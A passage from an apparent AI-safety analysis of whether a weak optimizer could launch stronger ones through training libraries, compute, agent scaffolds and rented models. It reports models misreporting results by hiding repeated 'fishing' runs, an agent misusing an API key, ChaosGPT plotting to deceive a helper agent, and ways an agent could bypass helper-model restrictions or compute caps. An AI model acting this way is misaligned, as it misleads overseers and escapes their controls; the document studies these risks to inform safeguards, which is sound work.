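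A framework such as Miles prevents most of these mistakes, because its developers have already made and fixed them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the clearest example. With LlamaFactory and the AutoTrainess workflows, it completed a training run in every task that Gao and colleagues set it. Without a framework, it made only one update in Codex, which was damaged, and 73 in Claude Code, which didn't help. The comparison is loose, since supervised fine-tuning of a small model is easier than reinforcement learning with a large one. Zhou and colleagues didn't test an agent with access to Miles, which would have measured the framework's value directly.

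### Inventing a method instead of rebuilding one

The agents in both experiments rebuilt things that already exist in many public versions. Inventing a better training method is a different skill, and there is much weaker evidence that agents have it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 processor-hours to develop a new post-training method, without internet access. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal running times the figure was 15%. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

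Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the lucky ones. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. A system that relies on such an agent to build its optimizer would have to check whether the optimizer works.

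Knowing about a method isn't always enough for an agent to rebuild it. Newer models that had evidently read the SDPO paper during training didn't match its results either, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad experiments. Claude Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Agents seem to do better with well-known methods such as PPO, GRPO and AlphaZero, which have many working examples and accounts of what goes wrong. For a method from a single recent paper, a library still provides something that the best models lack.

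*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve existing training algorithms. Each agent received a research project with a working algorithm and had four hours on one processor to change the code. The new code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden test scored the result. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 of them scored below the original. The best model averaged 0.250. The scale makes these results look worse than they are, because a perfect score is often impossible. In one task, it would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a hard mathematics competition.

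Of the agents' 263 attempts that changed anything, 141 only adjusted settings such as the length of training, the learning rate or the choice of saved version. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for instance through a new loss function, and their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Some of this difference arose because stronger models tried such changes more often. Even the best results usually came from applying a known idea somewhere new. In one task that came with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the agents with perfect scores discarded the algorithm, wrote a solver for the puzzle and trained the model to imitate the solver's moves.

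A larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, supports the same conclusion. In it, 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible, without internet access. The starting program needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models found the same useful ideas. The better models experimented more carefully, while weaker ones dropped an idea after one unlucky run or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea.

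Some evidence points the other way. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable added new ideas in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had mostly adjusted training length. But contests like this have an exact score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents make progress mainly where success is easy to verify, and that in much of AI research it isn't.

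Being unable to invent new algorithms does little to stop a mild optimizer from launching a stronger one, because existing algorithms are enough. Those that agents can already write from memory include the ones that trained the strongest game players and many of today's language models. The inability to invent matters more after launch, because it keeps the agent from improving its optimizer much beyond what people have published.

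### Whether computing power is the real limit

Whether an agent has a library or can write its own optimizer matters less if a lack of computing power stops most launches. Even a highly skilled system can't train anything without processors. The computing budget could then be the right thing to control, and the debate about tools would be a distraction.

The argument fails at the scale of these experiments. The Connect Four agents all used the same desktop computer, with a graphics card that costs a few hundred dollars. The ratings of their working programs ranged from about 400 for Gemini's weakest to over 2,000 for Claude Opus 4.7's best, a gap that implies odds of around 10,000 to 1 in a single game. Opus 4.7's networks were also less than a third as large as Opus 4.6's on average. In the reinforcement-learning task, all 11 agents had four processors for 12 hours, but only three did anything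 useful with them. That processor time would cost 240 dollars at an assumed 5 dollars per processor-hour, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fees were another 11 dollars.

Skill also determines how much computing an agent gets out of its processors. When agents had to train a language model from scratch, the software for producing fast code didn't support their new GB300 processors. Five agents fixed this themselves and got 795 to 923 trillion operations per second from each processor, while the other five that finished got 307 to 513. The five agents that did the most computing in total had the five best results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human recipe with half as much computing by training a smaller model with a better update rule. A fixed budget of processor-hours therefore restricts a skilled agent less than it appears to.

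More computing power doesn't quickly make up for missing ideas. Epoch AI's agents had more than 60 times as many processor-hours as those in the reinforcement-learning task and got much less from them, although their task was harder. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Claude Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after one day on eight processors, while GPT-5.6 Sol had closed 36% after six days. More time still helped a lot, since Fable 5 doubled its progress over the following week.

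The argument is stronger for large runs. OpenRSI, a project that is assembling tests of how well agents can develop AI models, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 processor-hours per run on H100s, an older type of Nvidia processor. At 2 dollars an hour, the largest would cost about 42,000 dollars. LLMZero's careful tuning of GRPO runs, described in the previous section, also took thousands of processor-hours per task. Every agent in the coding task started from a finished model with 30 billion parameters, which somebody else had paid to train. If such models weren't free to download, a lack of computing power would completely prevent the same launch.

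A cap on computing power can keep a mild optimizer from training a large model from scratch, however well it can program. The cap can't stop a skilled system from training a game player or adapting an existing model, because those tasks need less computing power than many ordinary software projects.

### Withholding libraries as a safeguard

If libraries weaken the protection that comes from lack of skill, a developer could try to restore it by withholding the libraries from a mild optimizer. These experiments suggest that this works for weak systems but does little to limit strong ones.

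The invented example of 40 steps without a library and 5 steps with one shows why. Suppose a weak agent gets each step right 80% of the time and a strong agent 99% of the time. The chance that every step succeeds is then:

| | 40 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 1 in 7,500 | 33% |
| Strong agent | 67% | 95% |

Without the library, the weak agent is 2,500 times less likely to succeed, while the strong agent's chance of success falls by less than half. Real agents can test their work and try again, which narrows the difference between the columns for any agent that notices its mistakes. The three best agents in the reinforcement-learning task did notice theirs, and for them the main disadvantage of not having Miles was the extra time and fees they needed.

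The lack of a library does limit weaker agents, but not reliably. This protection can disappear quickly, as it did in the three months between the first attempts at Connect Four and the published results. A developer who sees an agent fail without libraries also has to rule out that it stopped early, as GPT-5.4 did in most of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 did at its lower settings.

Withholding a library also has disadvantages. An agent determined to finish its task will write its own optimizer, which will lack the warnings and tested defaults of a public library. Most of the resulting failures only waste computing time. But an optimizer with a faulty reward can still learn, and the agent that counted cancelled attempts as failures was training its model partly on its own software's errors. A developer reviewing the agent's work can also spot a call to a known library more easily than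 a training loop spread over several thousand lines of new code.

The safeguard is also hard to apply completely. Blocking downloads is simple, but a strong model has been trained on the libraries' source code, and removing that code from its training data would take away much of its programming skill. To prevent a system at the level of Claude Opus 5.5 from launching an optimizer, a developer would do better to limit processors and monitor what runs on them than to restrict which packages the system can install.

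## Agent scaffolds and rented models

A system can get around limits on its own processors by using somebody else's. AI companies rent out language models by the token, and a scaffold can turn a rented model into an agent. The scaffold is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. A system that can't write or train an optimizer can therefore start an agent far more capable than anything it could build. Unlike a hyperparameter search, such an agent may also be able to act freely in the world.

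### How the loop works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's Codex makes an agent out of one. Other scaffolds do much the same:

1. Put the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's goal into a prompt.
2. Send the prompt to the model.
3. If the reply asks for a tool, such as a command to run on the computer, run it.
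4. Add the request and the tool's output to the prompt, and return to step 2.
5. If the reply doesn't ask for a tool, show it to the user and stop.

Without error handling, this takes only a few lines of Python:

```
messages = [instructions, goal]
while True:
    reply = model(messages, tools)
    messages.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        break
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
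        messages.append(run(call))
```

Suppose the goal is to find a cheap train ticket. The model's first reply might contain a request for a timetable search. The scaffold runs the search and adds the request and the resulting list of trains to the prompt. The model's next reply might contain a request for prices from a second website. After a few more rounds, the model recommends a ticket and the loop ends.

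The model keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt has to contain all the information needed for the task. The prompt grows with every round, and when it gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A scaffold can also stop when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, or pause until a person approves an action, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents.

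Users don't have to write even the short loop above. mini-swe-agent is a free scaffold with about 100 lines of code for the agent itself, and its project page shows how to start it:

```
agent = DefaultAgent(
    LitellmModel(model_name=...),
    LocalEnvironment(),
)
agent.run("Write a sudoku game")
```

The user fills in a model's name and changes the sentence in the last line. There is no list of tools because the agent has only a command line, which it can use to run any other program on the machine.

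An optimization library supplies only the search algorithm, but a scaffold with a rented model covers nearly all six requirements for a launch. The user states the objective in a sentence, the model does the searching and most of the diagnosis, the model's provider supplies the computing power, and the tools act on the result. Only the evaluator is missing, and the loop runs without one because the model determines when the task is finished.

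### Agents that start other agents

*AOrchestra* (2026), which describes a system for creating agents automatically, defines an agent by four things: an instruction, the background information it starts with, its tools and its model. All four are text or names, so a language model can write them. In Claude Code, the scaffold from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, a complete definition of a helper agent can look like this:

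```
---
name: ticket-finder
description: Finds cheap train tickets
tools: WebSearch, WebFetch
model: opus
---
Compare all routes and report the cheapest ticket.
```

A user can write this file or ask Claude to write it, and Claude Code usually loads it within seconds. Claude then decides when to use the helper. By default, a helper runs on the same model as the agent that started it, but Claude can choose a different model when it starts one. Helpers can also start their own helpers, up to a fixed depth. Anthropic suggests using cheaper models for simple jobs, but an agent running on a small model can also start a helper on a large one unless an administrator has blocked it. The name "opus" normally refers to whichever version Anthropic currently assigns to it, so an unchanged file can start a stronger agent after an update.

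Delegating well takes some skill. *The Harness Effect* (2026) reports delegation reliability scores of 0.86 and 0.85 for the two strongest models it tested, 0.58 for GLM 5.1, and 0.42 to 0.45 for fast, cheap models. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage other agents, lists common mistakes, such as giving a helper a vague role like "help me think" or starting several helpers for the same job.

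*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how different helpers affect scores on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Helpers designed for this task, including one that compares the two programs' behaviour, raised the scores of two strong models by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Helpers with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered both models' scores.

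A group of agents can handle difficult work when a strong agent delegates the tasks. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that translates a mathematical theory into machine-checkable proofs. A managing agent chooses each helper's role, instructions, files and model. One helper can search the existing library for useful results and leave a memo, which the managing agent passes to the helper that writes the proof.

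These difficulties come from dividing a task and combining the results. A weak system that hands its whole task to one stronger model avoids most of them, since it only has to pass on the goal.

### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

AutoGPT, a free program released on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's GPT-4, was the first scaffold to become widely known. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained, the user provided only a high-level goal, and the model made a plan and carried it out step by step. The program could search the web, save files as a kind of memory, and start other language-model agents.

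Within days, somebody used it to create ChaosGPT. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reported that ChaosGPT's goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The user ran it in "continuous" mode, which meant it was supposed to keep going until it succeeded.

ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It started a helper agent on GPT-3.5 to do more research, but the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the helper into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching by itself. When Vice published its report, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

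In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety concluded that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to do harm. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on GPT-3.5, which was weaker than the best model available at the time. AutoGPT's users also had trouble with ordinary goals, because the agent forgot what it had done and repeated the same subtask. The Center also warned that once agents can cause severe harm, a request from one person will be enough for that harm to happen.

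Scaffolds have changed much less since 2023 than models have. mini-swe-agent is simpler than AutoGPT, yet with Gemini 3 Pro it solves 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, shows how much of this performance comes from the model. mini-swe-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, released less than a year apart. By late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 could write a working reinforcement-learning system in 12 hours inside a scaffold built around the same kind of loop.

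A repeat of ChaosGPT with a current commercial model would probably fail because the model would refuse. The model is much less likely to refuse when a mild optimizer starts an agent, since the goal would be something like finding a cheap train ticket. In 2023, Vice similarly contrasted ChaosGPT with the paperclip maximizer, which does its damage while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal.

### How much a scaffold adds to a fixed model

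Several groups have measured what happens when the scaffold changes and the model stays the same:

| Test | Model | One scaffold | Another scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 7.7 (OpenCode) | 19.7 (Codex) |
| PostTrainBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 14.9 (OpenCode) | 18.1 (Gemini CLI) |
| PostTrainBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.3 (OpenCode) | 17.1 (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | GLM-5.1 | 52.5 (minimal) | 65.5 (full) |
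| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | GPT-5.4 | 55.0 (minimal) | 63.5 (full) |
| SWE-bench Pro, 300 tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.7 (mini-swe-agent) | 34.3 (OpenCode) |
| ProgramBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.1 (mini-swe-agent) | 52.5 (OpenCode) |

The first three rows come from Rank and colleagues, whose agents had to post-train small language models. Base models score 7.5 without any training, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max barely improved on that in OpenCode, a scaffold that works with models from many companies. The OpenCode figures are from single runs, but the native scores varied by only a few points between runs, so a 12-point gap is unlikely to be chance. A user who picks the wrong scaffold can therefore lose nearly all the benefit of a strong model.

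Claude Opus 4.5 had equal averages in OpenCode and Claude Code, but its results on individual tests differed widely. On school arithmetic, the models it trained scored 54.4 in OpenCode and 28.5 in Claude Code, while on function calling they scored 43.0 and 61.7. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes the same pattern on other benchmarks, where a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without making it better overall.

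In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model. They ran three models in three versions of a scaffold. The minimal version had no retries or checks, while the full version had both and could also return to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the three models differed by only 2.5 to 5 points when they used the same scaffold. The difference between models was small partly because Zhang and colleagues chose models of nearly equal strength.

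In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded on 642 programming tasks, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the choice of task. The scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Zhang and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps, which may explain part of the disagreement, because a scaffold that wastes steps will then fail tasks it could have solved with more. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, also found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

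The effect also depends on the task. For fixing bugs, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's lead over mini-swe-agent shrank from 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 points with the strongest. Fixing a bug usually means changing a few functions, which a strong model can do with little help. On ProgramBench, where models must plan, write and test a whole program, only the newest models benefited consistently from the more elaborate scaffold. Weaker models couldn't make good use of the extra tools.

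Very small models need the most help. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five scaffolds, on 18 tasks that each required the agent to produce files. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files. This happened in 6% of runs in Mingbird, which Wang and Huang designed for small models, and 69% of runs in mini-swe-agent.

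Mingbird checks whether the work exists before it accepts the model's claim to have finished. Switching off these checks made little difference to the scores, although Mingbird's designers had expected them to be its main advantage. A simpler rule, which blocks repeated actions, mattered far more for the smallest model. Without it, the model's average score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 of the 18 tasks produced no files. Weak models therefore still get stuck repeating actions, as AutoGPT did, and a few lines of somebody else's code can prevent much of this.

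### Renting a stronger model

Good scaffolding can't fully make up for a weak model, but replacing the model is even easier than choosing a scaffold, because in most scaffolds the model is a setting. Bolin notes that users can point Codex at any service with the same interface, and in BankerToolBench users can swap the model or the scaffold with one configuration change.

In the invented example, a launch took 40 steps without a library and 5 with one. Renting a model might take three: getting access to a paid service, naming a model and writing down the goal. If one person in 1,000 tries to launch an optimizer and gets each step right half the time, the base probability of a working launch is 0.000125. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then produce a working launch with a probability of at most 1.25%, about four times the limit with the 5-step library. One in 1,000 is probably too low for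 software work, where starting a helper agent is now a standard feature.

The fees are also small for many tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 post-trained a model for $4.62. Opening an account may be a bigger obstacle, since an AI system usually has no payment card or legal identity. But an agent running on a rented model already uses an account. In Claude Code, for example, helper agents draw on the same allowance as the main conversation. Likewise, the agent in PostTrainBench that misused its key to OpenAI's models didn't have to obtain the key itself.

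Lack of skill therefore provides almost no protection here, so the remaining protection comes from whoever controls access. The company that rents out the model can monitor how customers use it, refuse some requests and close accounts. An organization that uses Claude Code can restrict helpers to a list of models or a single model, or remove the tool that starts them. An agent that still has a command line and a valid key might get around these settings by calling the paid service directly, so limits on the key are safer. These controls don't apply to models that people can download, but the ones that fit on an ordinary graphics card, such as those in Wang and Huang's experiment, are much weaker than rented ones.

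A weak system may still be unable to evaluate the work it has paid for. In Wang and Huang's experiment, 85 of the 127 runs that produced no files ended without an error. A system that checked only for errors would have counted all 85 as successes. A stronger model leaves fewer jobs undone, but its mistakes may be harder for a weaker one to detect. Without a good evaluator, the weak system has to rely on the agent's own report.

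### Whether the result is a maximizer

A rented model in a simple loop isn't strictly a maximizer, because nothing in the loop scores the options. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as a stochastic policy, which draws actions at random with probabilities that depend on the prompt. An agent looking for a train ticket may stop at the first reasonable price, and a second run may end with a different train. The agent therefore looks more like a satisficer, or like a quantilizer with q = 1 that imitates the model's usual behaviour.

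However, developers have usually trained that behaviour with reinforcement learning. Much of the optimization then happens before the loop starts, and a model can choose highly optimized actions without comparing options at run time. Agents can also be persistent. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one, because failing agents usually kept trying. Persistence weakens the comparison with a satisficer, though it doesn't make an agent extreme by itself.

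Selection becomes explicit when the loop runs many times and keeps the best result. SWE-bench's leaderboard includes systems that make several attempts and review them, alongside simple loops. For a user who has a scoring function, this takes one more line:

```
best = max((agent.run(goal) for _ in range(100)), key=score)
```

One round of this loop is milder than it looks, because it can pick a result only if that result turns up in one of the N attempts. The probability of any particular result therefore grows at most N-fold. With 100 attempts, this is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 whose base distribution γ is the distribution of the agent's complete runs. The KL divergence from γ is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.6 nats for 100 attempts, compared with up to 4.6 nats for the quantilizer.

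The ceiling helps only if bad results are already rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 2% of its runs and cheating always gets the top score. The best of 100 runs will be a cheating run 87% of the time. The effect of selection also compounds over repeated rounds, as it does in CMA-ES. If each round starts from the previous winner, ten rounds of 100 attempts could raise the probability of a particular sequence of changes by a factor of up to 10^20. This is hard optimization by ordinary standards, although the search is still limited to what the model proposes.

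Keeping the best attempt seems to have helped modestly on well-tested software tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* attributes a 2–4% lead in companies' own SWE-bench results to the combined effect of choosing among candidates, better prompts and more computing power.

The method also works best where attempts have no lasting consequences. Software agents can write 100 versions of a program in isolated copies of a project and discard 99, but an agent that bought 100 train tickets to compare them would have to pay for them all. If a language model graded 100 plans instead, before any were carried out, the process would favor plans that the grader overrates.

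How hard a launched agent optimizes therefore depends largely on choices that take little skill: the wording of the goal, the number of attempts and whether each attempt builds on the last. In Claude Code, an agent that starts a helper can set the helper's effort level and limit its number of rounds. Those settings restrict how much work the helper does, but even a tightly limited helper can choose an extreme action if that is the quickest way to reach its goal.
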